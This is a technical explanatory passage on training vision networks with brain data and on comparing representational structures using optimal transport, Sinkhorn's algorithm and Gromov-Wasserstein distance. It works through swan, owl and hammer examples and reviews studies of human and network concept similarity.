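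These categories were new to the brain encoder, the part of BrainSem that converts fMRI responses into embeddings, but probably not to CLIP, which supplied the picture embeddings and had learned from a huge collection of captioned images. CLIP's parameters also stayed fixed, so BrainSem moves the brain embeddings towards the network's, the reverse of what brain supervision requires.

When Chen and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, BrainSem's had a clear boundary between living and non-living things, while the raw fMRI data and CLIP's embeddings each had only a weak one. Two-dimensional projections can exaggerate or hide such boundaries, and training on category labels probably tightened BrainSem's clusters. Still, the result helps to motivate the later work because it suggests that combining fMRI data with CLIP's embeddings can give a clearer structure than either has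 alone.

Contrastive training can erase similarities that a human-like network should have. Suppose a brain response to a swan has a similarity of 0.8 to the swan picture, 0.3 to an owl and 0.1 to a hammer. The loss is 0.74, but it falls to 0.69 if the owl's similarity drops to 0.1, the same as the hammer's. Training therefore favours erasing the swan's closer relation to the owl. It even pushes the owl away slightly harder than the hammer, because the owl's similarity is higher. The loss doesn't reward keeping the relation, though it can survive because similar brain responses are hard to separate and a frozen CLIP keeps its embeddings of the two bird pictures fixed.

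Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, used a contrastive loss in the direction that brain supervision needs, with brain embeddings as the teacher and a network as the student. Their total loss is

total loss = (1 − α) × task loss + α × transfer loss

The transfer loss has two versions. One is a contrastive loss like BrainSem's, with one match for each input. The other is meant for tasks such as driving, in which the network's experience can't exactly match a person's. It minimises the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the brain and network embeddings, for inputs that people saw and that resemble the network's training examples. Both embeddings must therefore have the same length. This is the strictest brain loss described here, because the network must reproduce the brain embedding itself.

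Aquino and colleagues tested these losses on a memory task, using recordings of single neurons from people with epilepsy, and on reconstructing road scenes for autonomous driving. They concluded that networks with brain supervision learned faster and made more accurate predictions. The later conference version, *Brain2Model Learning*, makes the weaker claim that the networks learned faster, were more accurate, or both. Neither task involved arranging object concepts, so the results support the general approach but provide little evidence that it would align a model's concept similarities with people's.

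McClure and Kriegeskorte's RDM-based loss works on any two inputs, whether or not they belong to named classes. Aquino and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their objection that methods based on RDMs need classes defined in advance and so are unsuitable for continuous tasks such as driving. The loss does need a teacher's distance for each pair, so both systems must have processed the same inputs.

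### Evidence from 600 networks

Most of these studies test one or two networks on a few brains, so it is hard to tell how much brain supervision usually adds. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far. It compares more than 600 networks with eight datasets: three of electrode recordings from macaques, two of human fMRI, two of EEG and one of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

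Their alignment score measures how well a network predicts brain responses to new pictures. For each brain region, they chose the network's best-matching layer, fitted a linear readout to part of the brain data, and correlated the predicted responses with the measured ones. They then corrected the correlation for the noise ceiling, so a score of 1 would mean predicting the responses as well as the noise in the data allows.

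#### What ordinary training achieves

Ordinary training, without brain data, improved alignment until it levelled off, in every type of recording. Adding training pictures helped more than adding parameters. Network design mattered a great deal when training data were scarce. CORnet-S did well with very little training, whereas vision transformers, which make fewer built-in assumptions about images, started poorly but could overtake it with enough data. Large networks of different designs ended up with similar scores, and so did CLIP and DINOv2, despite big differences in size and training data.

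Alignment levels off as the backbone grows, so making it larger still is unlikely to add much, which is a reason to try brain supervision. The levelling-off also fits the earlier finding that larger versions of DINOv2 were no better at sorting pictures into broad categories, although the two measures are quite different.

#### What brain data add

Gokce and colleagues then fine-tuned several networks on brain data. They fitted the readouts first and froze them, so any further drop in prediction error had to come from changes to the network. During training, they alternated between batches of brain data, using squared prediction error as the loss, and batches of ImageNet pictures, using the usual classification loss.

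Training on brain data raised the average alignment of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. The larger ViT-L gained the most alignment, from 0.539 to 0.547, and also lost some accuracy. In ordinary training, by contrast, the more accurate networks had been better aligned.

An improvement of 0.006 closes only about 1% of the gap between 0.529 and a perfect score. A more flexible readout shared between participants made a bigger difference, raising the average on six of the datasets from 0.516 to 0.527 without any change to the network. Fitting the readouts to more brain data had an even larger effect. Small differences in alignment between studies may therefore reflect how alignment was measured more than differences between the networks.

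The gains varied by dataset and model. More brain data gave larger gains on almost every dataset, with no sign of levelling off. The exception was a very noisy EEG dataset, where fine-tuning slightly reduced alignment. Vision transformers generally benefited most, while two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S, gained little and sometimes got worse.

Given these results, training a network to predict the Kyoto responses would probably bring only small gains, because the training set has just 1,200 pictures. Gokce and colleagues left two datasets out of fine-tuning because they were too small, and one of those had 3,200 pictures. The Kyoto set does have five responses to each picture, and a different loss may need less data.

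Training on later visual areas improved alignment more than training on early ones. Gokce and colleagues suggest that this is because the later layers of a network can undo a change made in its early layers, and because later brain areas respond to more abstract properties that different experiments have in common. *Monkey upload* (2026), which describes a method for training networks on macaque recordings from several stages of vision, adds the familiar problem that early visual responses are very sensitive to small changes in a picture. These are all reasons to use higher areas, as the brain-in-the-loop procedure does.

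#### Transfer and overtraining

The improvement from fine-tuning mostly persisted on other datasets, which suggests that networks learned more than the peculiarities of one experiment. The table gives the average change in the alignment of ViT-S under two training regimes. The stronger regime used a learning rate, or step size, 50 times as large and five times as many passes through the data.

| Tested on | Gentle training | Strong training |
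|---|---|---|
| The dataset used for training | +0.0112 | −0.1615 |
| Another dataset of the same recording type | +0.0058 | −0.0511 |
| A dataset of a different recording type | +0.0049 | −0.0404 |

With gentle training, nearly half the gain carried over to a different kind of recording. Training on fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset improved predictions of one EEG dataset more than predictions of the THINGS fMRI data. The network seems to have learned something about visual processing that doesn't depend on the recording method.

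Strong training did much more harm than gentle training did good, especially on the dataset used for training. A large network can fit a limited set of noisy responses in many ways, most of which won't help with new pictures. One safeguard is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. In ViT-S, its average gain was 0.0042, compared with 0.0059 for training the whole network.

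LoRA has since worked well at a much larger scale. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, used it to adapt nine models that process video, sound and text to fMRI data from people watching the television series *Friends*. The largest model had 104 billion parameters. The correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.032 to 0.066 higher than with frozen models that had the same kind of readout. On the model they studied most closely, LoRA did at least as well as adjusting all the parameters. When they refitted only the readout for a person whose data had been left out of the adaptation, the model kept 97% of the gain.

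These gains are much larger than those of Gokce and colleagues, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Ying and colleagues trained the readout together with the model, used a loss with no term to protect the model's other abilities, and reported correlations without correcting for noise. Their results still show that brain data can change even very large models in ways that hold for new people, but they don't show whether the changed models arrange concepts more as people do.

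Gokce and colleagues also ran a permutation control, in which they shuffled the brain responses among the pictures before fine-tuning. Alignment fell substantially, both on the training dataset and on others, so the gains depend on matching each picture with the correct response. Other experiments give less clear evidence that the brain signal itself produces the improvement. Ying and colleagues cite work in which training on shuffled targets sometimes gave much of the same benefit.

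### Relations and coordinates

A model can get better at predicting voxels without its similarity structure improving, as the background-feature example showed. Gokce and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. When they repeated their analysis of ordinary training with standard RSA, the trends went in the same direction but were weaker. This may be partly technical, because they didn't correct the RSA scores for noise and had chosen the layers based on how well they predicted responses.

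Two changes to a network's embeddings illustrate the underlying difference. Rotating all of them together mixes the individual numbers but preserves every distance and angle, while stretching them tenfold along one direction changes most distances.

| Change to the embeddings | Voxel prediction, readout refitted | Match between RDMs | Match between paired embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate all of them together | Same | Same | Different |
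| Stretch them along one direction | Same | Different | Different |

The first column assumes a linear readout with no penalty on large weights. Such a readout can compensate for both stretching and rotation, so a prediction loss can be just as low for a stretched network as for one with a human-like arrangement. An RDM loss changes with stretching but not with rotation, which is right if only the arrangement of concepts matters. Losses that compare paired embeddings directly change with both, as does a prediction loss with a frozen readout. These losses tie the network to one set of coordinates, even though the axes of a brain embedding depend on arbitrary choices, such as how researchers compressed the voxels.

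Like representational similarity analysis (RSA), training a network to match the relations between brain responses doesn't require the network and the brain to share coordinates. The usual loss on representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) requires knowing which brain response belongs with which picture or concept, but transport-based methods can estimate the pairing.

Matching the distances between concepts doesn't determine which features the network uses. Suppose the brain data put the swan close to the owl and far from the hammer. A network can reproduce those distances with a feature for living things, for faces or for outdoor scenes, and all three give the same RDM for these pictures. They differ on a tree, which is alive but has no face, and on a doll, which has a face but isn't alive. Training on more concepts rules out more of these alternatives, but 150 categories can't rule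 out all of them. Where the network places a new concept therefore depends largely on the features the backbone already has and how far training allows them to change.

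## Matching brain responses to images by optimal transport

When brain responses have been separated from the pictures that caused them, optimal transport can pair them up again using only a table of distances between every response and every picture. It finds the pairing with the lowest total distance. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) introduces the problem with the example of shipping a raw material from warehouses to factories as cheaply as possible, given a price for each route. Here the responses are the warehouses, the pictures are the factories and the distances are the prices.

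### Weights, costs and plans

Take n responses and m images. Response i has a weight aᵢ and image j has a weight bⱼ, and the two sets of weights have the same total. The cost matrix C contains the cost Cᵢⱼ of matching one unit of response i to image j. A transport plan P is a table of the same shape, in which Pᵢⱼ says how much of response i goes to image j. No entry can be negative, each row must sum to its response's weight, and each column must sum to its image's weight. The best plan minimises

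total cost = sum of Pᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ over all pairs

The lowest total cost is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. Strictly, the name applies only when the costs are based on a true distance, for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance isn't a true distance, because two steps of 45 degrees have a distance of 0.29 each, while a single step of 90 degrees has a distance of 1. Chen and colleagues use cosine costs and keep the name, and the method works the same way.

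Suppose the costs for three responses and three images are as follows, with a weight of 1 on every response and image:

| | Swan image | Owl image | Hammer image |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swan response** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| **Owl response** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **Hammer response** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Matching each response to its nearest image assigns both bird responses to the swan image, because the owl response is slightly closer to the swan image (0.3) than to the owl image (0.4). The swan column then sums to 2 and the owl column to 0, which breaks the rule for columns. Of the six one-to-one pairings, two match the hammer response to the hammer image. The correct one has a total distance of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the one that swaps the birds has a total distance of 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The other four each total at least 1.8.

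Optimal transport chooses the correct pairing because moving the owl response to the owl image adds only 0.1, while moving the swan response there would add 0.2. Matching this way could help with noisy fMRI data, in which many responses may lie closest to the same few images.

A plan may also split a response between several images. *Computational Optimal Transport* proves that splitting is unnecessary when both sets have the same number of items and all weights are equal, because at least one optimal plan is one-to-one.

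The column rule helps only if the weights are right. With two swan responses, one hammer response and one image of each object, the swan image needs a weight of 2 and the hammer image a weight of 1. If both images had a weight of 1.5, half a unit of swan response would have to be matched to the hammer image.

Checking every one-to-one pairing soon becomes impossible, since two sets of 50 items can be paired in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Exact algorithms avoid this search but are still slow. *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013) reports that their running time grows a little faster than the cube of the number of items, and that a single problem with a few hundred items could take more than a few seconds. Training a network may involve solving thousands of such problems.

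### Adding an entropy term

Cuturi's remedy was to add a reward for spreading the plan out:

minimise: total cost − ε × H(P), where H(P) = −sum of Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

H is the plan's entropy, which is higher when the plan spreads its weight over more pairs, and ε sets how strongly entropy counts. Transport researchers had already used an entropy term for decades, because the minimum-cost plan concentrates traffic on a few routes while real traffic is more spread out.

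The new problem has a solution with a simple form. To find it, introduce a multiplier fᵢ for each row rule and gⱼ for each column rule, and set the derivative with respect to each Pᵢⱼ to zero:

Cᵢⱼ + ε(log Pᵢⱼ + 1) − fᵢ − gⱼ = 0

Solving for Pᵢⱼ gives

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ × Kᵢⱼ × vⱼ

with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), uᵢ = exp(fᵢ/ε − 1) and vⱼ = exp(gⱼ/ε).

The table K is called the kernel, and its entries are largest for the pairs with the lowest cost. Each uᵢ rescales a whole row and each vⱼ a whole column. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves that exactly one plan has this form and also satisfies the row and column rules. The plan has n × m entries, but finding it requires only n + m scaling numbers. Every entry in the plan is positive, so even the swan response is matched slightly to the hammer image.

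### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the scaling numbers by correcting the rows and columns in turn. It starts with every vⱼ equal to 1 and repeats two steps:

1. Set uᵢ = aᵢ / (sum over j of Kᵢⱼvⱼ), which makes every row sum correct.
2. Set vⱼ = bⱼ / (sum over i of Kᵢⱼuᵢ), which makes every column sum correct but usually disturbs the rows a little.

This is one iteration for the example with ε = 1. Each cell lists the values for the swan, owl and hammer images in that order.

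| | Kernel | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swan response** | 0.82, 0.67, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.21 | 0.41, 0.36, 0.22 |
| **Owl response** | 0.74, 0.67, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.24 | 0.38, 0.37, 0.25 |
| **Hammer response** | 0.41, 0.45, 0.90 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.53 |
| **Column sums** | 1.97, 1.79, 1.76 | 1.06, 0.97, 0.97 | 1, 1, 1 |

The swan row of the kernel sums to 1.90, so step 1 divides its entries by 1.90. The swan column then sums to 1.06, so step 2 divides its entries by 1.06. The rows now sum to 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, and further iterations remove the remaining error. Statisticians and engineers used this procedure long before Richard Sinkhorn, who is usually credited with proving in 1964 that it converges. The procedure consists of multiplying and dividing whole tables, which graphics processors do very quickly.

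With cosine costs and ε = 1, step 1 produces the same fraction as in BrainSem's contrastive loss, which compares a response's similarity to one image with its similarity to all the others. Step 2 then rescales across responses, so an image matched to too many of them gets a smaller share of each.

### How the entropy weight changes the plan

Running the algorithm until it settles gives very different plans for ε = 1 and ε = 0.05:

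| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Swan response** | 0.41, 0.37, 0.22 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |
| **Owl response** | 0.38, 0.37, 0.25 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.00 |
| **Hammer response** | 0.21, 0.26, 0.53 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| **Total cost** | 1.35 | 0.73 |

The exact plan has a transport cost of 0.70, compared with 1.60 for a plan that spreads everything evenly. With ε = 1, the plan is closer to the even one, and slightly more of the owl response still goes to the swan image (0.376) than to the owl image (0.373). Taking the largest entry in each row would therefore repeat the nearest-neighbour mistake, even though the columns sum correctly. With ε = 0.05, the largest entries are all correct, and with ε = 0.01, the correct bird entries rise to 0.99.

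What matters is the size of ε relative to the differences in cost. At small values of ε the hammer hardly affects the birds, and the ratio of a correct bird entry to a swapped one is

exp(gap / 2ε)

where the gap is the 0.1 difference between the two pairings' costs. Multiplying every cost and ε by ten would leave the plan unchanged.

A diffuse plan isn't always worse. When Cuturi used transport costs to classify handwritten digits, the version with entropy made fewer errors than the exact one. The best ε was usually about a ninth of the median cost. In the bird example that would be 0.044, close to the smaller of the two values. Chen and colleagues use ε = 1. Since cosine distances can't exceed 2, no entry in their kernel can be more than about 7.4 times as large as another, which keeps their plans quite diffuse. Such a plan can still guide training, because training requires only the direction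 in which to change the costs.

Small values of ε also make the calculation harder. With ε = 0.05, the swan row sums to 0.66 and the owl row to 1.34 after one iteration, so the algorithm needs more iterations to settle. With ε = 0.001, the kernel entries in both bird rows are too small for the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning, so the computer rounds them to zero and then has to divide by zero. Working with logarithms avoids this but is usually slower.

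### Passing gradients through the matching

Training a network requires gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the loss depends on the plan, the plan must respond to small changes in the costs. An exact plan usually doesn't. The table shows what happens to the share of the owl response that goes to the owl image as the cost of that pair changes and the other costs stay fixed:

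| Owl–owl cost | Exact plan | Plan with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | tie | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.27 |

The exact plan stays the same until the cost reaches 0.5, then switches to the swapped pairing. Its gradient is zero on either side of the switch, so it can't guide training. With entropy, the share changes smoothly. Near a cost of 0.40, lowering the cost by 0.01 raises the share by about 0.02. A loss that rewards a larger share for the correct pair therefore moves the owl response and the owl image closer together.

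This problem affects the plan more than the total cost. Even without entropy, the lowest total cost changes smoothly except where plans tie, and its gradient with respect to each Cᵢⱼ is Pᵢⱼ. Entropy is needed when the loss uses the plan's entries directly, as Chen and colleagues' loss does.

There are two common ways to compute the gradient. One treats each Sinkhorn iteration as a layer of the network and works backwards through them all. As *Supervised Quantile Normalization for Low-rank Matrix Approximation* (2020) points out, this means storing every iteration, and a small ε can require several hundred. The other, implicit differentiation, uses the equations that the final plan satisfies, so the intermediate steps can be discarded. *A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (2022) gives a general algorithm that returns gradients for the costs and for both sets of weights.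 The implicit method assumes that the iterations have converged, so stopping early makes its gradients approximate.

### The need for a common space

The example started with a table of costs, but an fMRI scanner and a vision network don't supply one, since voxels and embeddings can't be compared directly. Usually, two learned encoders convert the brain responses and the images into lists of numbers of the same length. *Optimal Transport for Brain-Image Alignment* also relies on such a shared embedding space.

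The two encoders' vectors must have corresponding entries as well as equal length. Suppose the fMRI encoder represents the swan as (1, 0) and the hammer as (0, 1). If the image encoder does the same, both correct pairs have a cost of 0. If it puts the two numbers in the opposite order, the distance between the two images stays the same, but each correct pair now has a cost of 1 and each wrong pair a cost of 0. Optimal transport would then return the wrong pairing, and a smaller ε would only put more weight on the wrong pairs.

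The encoders can learn this correspondence from correct pairs, which Chen and colleagues have because they know which picture each person saw. They use the transport plan to measure how well the encoders recover these known pairs, rather than to discover unknown ones, and training adjusts the encoders to recover them better. For a concept left out of training, the transport costs depend on how well both encoders generalise, and a low cost may reflect an encoder's error as easily as a real similarity. Gromov-Wasserstein distance doesn't need a common space because it compares only the distances within each set.

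## Comparing similarity structures by Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance is the mismatch between two similarity structures under the best possible pairing of their items. Its only inputs are the distances among the brain responses and the distances among the network's embeddings.

Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, introduced the measure for matching shapes, such as two proteins. Like a comparison of RDMs, it is unaffected by rotation. An older measure, the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, is also unaffected by rotation, but it depends on the worst mismatch and is very hard to compute. Mémoli used an average mismatch instead, and replaced strict correspondences with transport plans.

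### The four-index sum

Let D be the brain's table of distances, D′ the network's, and P a transport plan between the two sets of concepts. The version of GW distance most common in this field is

GW distance = minimum over all plans P of: sum over i, j, k, l of (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Pᵢₖ × Pⱼₗ

Here i and j stand for two concepts in the brain data, and k and l for two concepts in the network. Suppose i and k are both the swan, and j and l are both the owl. Then Dᵢⱼ is the distance between swan and owl in the brain data, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between them in the network. Pᵢₖ is how much of the brain's swan the plan assigns to the network's swan, and Pⱼₗ is the same for the owl. The squared difference between the two distances counts only to the extent that the plan makes both matches.

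In ordinary optimal transport, the penalty for matching two items is fixed, whereas in GW distance it depends on the other matches. For example, how well the brain's representation of a swan matches the network's depends on which of the network's representations the plan matches to the brain's owl and hammer.

Take these distances:

| | Swan–owl | Swan–hammer | Owl–hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brain** | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
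| **Network** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each concept has a weight of 1/3. The sum has 81 terms, but a one-to-one matching makes only nine of them count, each with a weight of 1/9. Three of the nine compare an item's distance to itself, which is zero in both systems. The other six include each pair of concepts twice. The cost of a one-to-one matching is therefore 2/9 of the sum of the three squared differences. For the correct matching this is

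2/9 × [(0.2 − 0.4)² + (0.9 − 0.9)² + (0.7 − 0.6)²] = 2/9 × 0.05 = 0.011

A plan that swaps the birds pairs the brain's swan–hammer distance of 0.9 with the network's owl–hammer distance of 0.6, and the brain's owl–hammer distance of 0.7 with the network's swan–hammer distance of 0.9.

| Matching | Sum of squared differences | Cost | Correlation between the reordered RDMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.94 |
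| Swan and owl swapped | 0.17 | 0.038 | 0.61 |
| Swan and hammer swapped | 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.39 |

The other three one-to-one matchings have mismatches between 0.100 and 0.167. Plans that split concepts can't get below 0.011 either. Mémoli proved that no plan can have a smaller mismatch than pairing the two lists of distances in order of size, and in this example the correct matching pairs them that way. The GW distance is therefore 0.011. Mémoli's original definition halves the square root of this number, which gives 0.053 and doesn't change the best plan.

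The last column shows how GW distance relates to RSA. RSA computes the correlation only for the correct pairing, while computing GW distance involves a search over all pairings. Among one-to-one matchings with equal weights, the matching with the lowest cost always has the highest Pearson correlation, because re-pairing the items reorders the distances without changing their values. The labels are needed only afterwards, to check how many items the plan matched correctly.

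Unlike a correlation, GW distance also depends on scale. Doubling every distance in the network would raise the GW distance without changing the best plan. Researchers therefore usually put the tables on a common scale before comparing GW distances across models.

### Matchings that fit equally well

Mémoli proved that the distance is zero only if some matching preserves every distance and every weight. (The proof assumes true distances, so it doesn't strictly cover cosine distance.) But there may be several such matchings, and GW distance can't choose between them. In the example, swapping the birds adds

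4/9 × (brain's swan–hammer − brain's owl–hammer) × (network's swan–hammer − network's owl–hammer)

to the cost, which is 4/9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.027. If either difference is zero, the swap costs nothing extra. For example, if the brain put both birds at 0.8 from the hammer, the correct matching and the swap would both cost 0.020. The only thing that tells the swan from the owl here is that one of them is further from the hammer.

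Noise can make the wrong matching fit better than the correct one, which is worse than a tie. If noise changed the brain's distances to 0.75 for swan and hammer and 0.80 for owl and hammer, the swap's mismatch would be 0.007 lower than the correct matching's. Adding more concepts usually helps. For example, if both systems also contained a duck, and placed it nearer to the swan than to the owl, the swap would create new mismatches.

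Ties of this kind explain how a high RSA score can coexist with poor matching. For example, we can add a saw to the brain's three concepts, at a distance of 0.4 from the hammer and 0.8 from each bird, and compare the result with a cruder network. In that network, the distance is 0.2 between the birds, 0.4 between the tools and 0.8 between any bird and any tool. The correlation between the two RDMs is 0.97, but four matchings tie for the best fit, because swapping the two birds, the two tools or both leaves the network's distances unchanged. All four match birds with birds and tools with tools, but only one matches every item correctly, and the correlation does not reveal this ambiguity.

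### Finding the best plan

Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon (2016), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Averaging of Kernel and Distance Matrices*, introduced the algorithm that most of this work uses. It adds the same entropy term as in ordinary optimal transport, again with a weight ε, and then repeats two steps:

1. Hold the current plan fixed and compute a cost for every possible match: Cᵢₖ = sum over j and l of (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Pⱼₗ. This is low if the distances from i to the other brain items resemble the distances from k to their current partners.
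2. Use these costs to find a new plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm.

The steps turn one hard problem into a series of ordinary transport problems, but the result depends on the starting plan. If the search starts from a plan that spreads every concept evenly, the first set of costs gives 0.243 for the correct matching of the three concepts and 0.247 for swapping the birds. With a small enough ε, the search then moves to the correct matching. If it starts from the swapped plan, the costs are 0.038 for keeping the swap and 0.060 for the correct matching, so the search keeps the swap. The correct matching has the higher cost here because step 1 calculates the cost of matching each bird while the other bird is matched to the wrong partner.

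The swapped plan is a local minimum, a plan that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. Moving the birds gradually from the swapped matching to the correct one raises the cost before lowering it:

| Share of each bird matched correctly | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.038 |
| 25% | 0.044 |
| 50% | 0.042 |
| 75% | 0.031 |
| 100% | 0.011 |

With hundreds of items there can be many local minima, and no practical test shows that a search has found the best one. Researchers therefore usually run the search many times from random starting plans and keep the result with the lowest GW distance.

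The entropy weight, ε, also needs tuning. A large ε blurs the plan but smooths over some of the local minima, while a small one makes the optimization more likely to get stuck in one. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience* introduced a toolbox called GWTune for this, and Oizumi Lab's *Toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport (GWTune)* describes the tuning as essential for finding good local minima. GWTune automatically searches many values of ε, and the user keeps the plan with the lowest GW distance, calculated without the entropy term, so the choice doesn't require labels. The suitable range varies with the data. Takahashi and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 0.001, whereas *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* searched up to 0.1. Both tried 500 values.

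With 1,854 items in each set, the full sum has about 12 trillion terms. Expanding the square reduces step 1 to a few matrix multiplications, but the number of operations still grows with the cube of the number of items, and the search repeats these multiplications in every round of every run. The computing required limited Takahashi and colleagues to testing five to eight models for each type of training.

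Researchers are still working on faster and more reliable methods. Liang and Yang (2026), in *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport*, point out that many practical solvers only approximate a step that their convergence proofs assume is exact. Their algorithm is meant to close this gap, though a solver that is guaranteed to converge may still not find the best plan. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) instead trains two networks, one for each set, whose embeddings supply the transport costs. Matching new items then requires solving only one ordinary transport problem instead of repeating the whole search.

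### Adding known costs

Sometimes there is partial information about which items correspond. Fused GW distance uses it by combining the two kinds of cost:

fused cost = (1 − α) × ordinary transport cost + α × GW cost

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the documentation for *ot.gromov*, part of the widely used software library PythonOT, includes solvers that set it to 0.5 by default. Even a weak cross-set cost can break a tie. If both birds are at a distance of 0.8 from the hammer in the brain, the correct matching and the swap each cost 0.020. The cross-set costs used earlier to illustrate optimal transport, with weights of 1/3, give 0.233 for the correct matching and 0.267 for the swap. With α = 0.5, the fused costs are 0.127 and 0.143, so the correct matching has the lower cost.

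*Aligning Individual Brains with Fused Unbalanced Gromov Wasserstein* uses a fused version of Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance to compare two people's brains. It matches points on the two cortical surfaces that respond similarly to the same stimuli, and the GW term penalizes matches that badly distort the layout of the surface. "Unbalanced" means that the weights don't have to add up exactly, so a functional area can be larger in one person than in another. The method increased the correlation between people's activity in new fMRI tasks.

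### Matching 1,854 objects between people and networks

GW distance can be a training loss, as in brain-in-the-loop supervision, but most of the evidence about how it behaves comes from its use in measurement. Takahashi and colleagues used it to test whether networks share only broad categories with people or also the finer arrangement of objects within those categories.

Their human RDM came from the THINGS odd-one-out judgements and covered all 1,854 objects. The networks' RDMs came from the final-layer embeddings of one photograph of each object. They compared 24 trained networks, with three untrained ones as a baseline. They ran the search 500 times for each network, with a new ε and a new random starting plan each time.

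They counted an exact match when the largest entry in an object's row of the plan belonged to the same object. Random pairing would get about one object in 1,854 right, or 0.05%. They counted a category match when the largest entry belonged to any object in the same category. There were 20 categories, such as animal, tool and vehicle, and chance was about 15%. They reported both rates for the plan with the lowest GW distance, and also the highest rate among all 500 plans, because a finite search can miss good plans.

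| Training | RSA correlation | Exact matches, lowest-GW plan | Category matches, lowest-GW plan | Category matches, best of 500 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (pictures and captions) | about 0.5 | about 20% for the best three of eight | about 50% for the same three | mostly above 40% |
| Class labels | about 0.4 | about 10% for the best | above 40% for the best | mostly above 40% |
| Pictures alone, then class labels | about 0.45 | about 10% for the best | above 40% for the best | mostly above 40% |
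| Pictures alone, contrastive (such as SimCLR) | about 0.4 | chance | chance | about 25% |

The table leaves out masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. One trained on pictures alone had an RSA correlation of about 0.1, and even its best plans matched at chance level. Its correlation was about 0.25 with class labels added.

RSA correlations are about 0.4 for both the networks trained on class labels and the contrastive ones, but the matching rates differ greatly. The most telling comparison is between SimCLR networks before and after further training on labels, with the same design and ImageNet pictures. The correlation rises only from about 0.4 to 0.45, yet exact matches in the lowest-GW plan rise from chance to about 10% in two of the three networks.

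The contrastive networks do contain some broad categories. When Takahashi and colleagues grouped the embeddings by a standard clustering method, the groups agreed with the human categories about as well as those from networks trained on labels. But this structure was too weak or too ambiguous for the GW search to recover without labels. It appeared in the matching only when the researchers used the labels to pick the best of 500 plans. Even then, the highest exact matching rate for a network trained on pictures alone was 1.46%, or 27 objects. The researchers describe this as chance, although the best of 500 random pairings would usually contain only about five correct matches.

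Most of the CLIP networks also failed to match in the plan with the lowest GW distance, yet their best plans got around 10% of the objects exactly right. Either the search missed a better plan, or a wrong matching fits the distances better than the correct one. Comparing the GW distance of the correct pairing with the lowest one found would help show which. If the correct pairing's is lower, the search missed a better plan. In either case, a failed match doesn't prove that two structures have little in common.

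Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language is critical for matching people's arrangement at the level of individual objects, though their own caveats weaken this somewhat. They think the odd-one-out task encourages people to judge by meaning instead of appearance, which favours networks trained with labels or captions. The networks also differ in design and training data, and the set doesn't include DINOv2, a much stronger network trained without captions or labels. Comparing SimCLR with and without labels avoids most of these problems, but it tests the effect of class labels, not captions.

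### Colours and emotions

The colour study, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), gives an example of how correlation and matching can differ. It compared judgements of 93 colours by 426 people with typical colour vision with those of two language models, which received each colour as a code. It also included 257 people with red-green colour blindness and two standard colour coordinate systems, RGB and LAB.

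| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Exact matches (chance 1.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB coordinates | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB coordinates | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

One structure matches almost every colour and the other almost none, even though their correlations, 0.77 and 0.71, seem close. The matching rates also don't follow the order of the correlations, since LAB has a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but fewer exact matches.

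A low rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Colours form a rough circle, which fits itself nearly as well when rotated, so a search could shift every colour some way round and still find a low mismatch. It isn't known whether this happened with LAB. High rates are strong evidence of shared structure, because so many wrong matchings were available. They also occur between people, as *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found when it matched the colour structures of people with typical colour vision to each other without labels.

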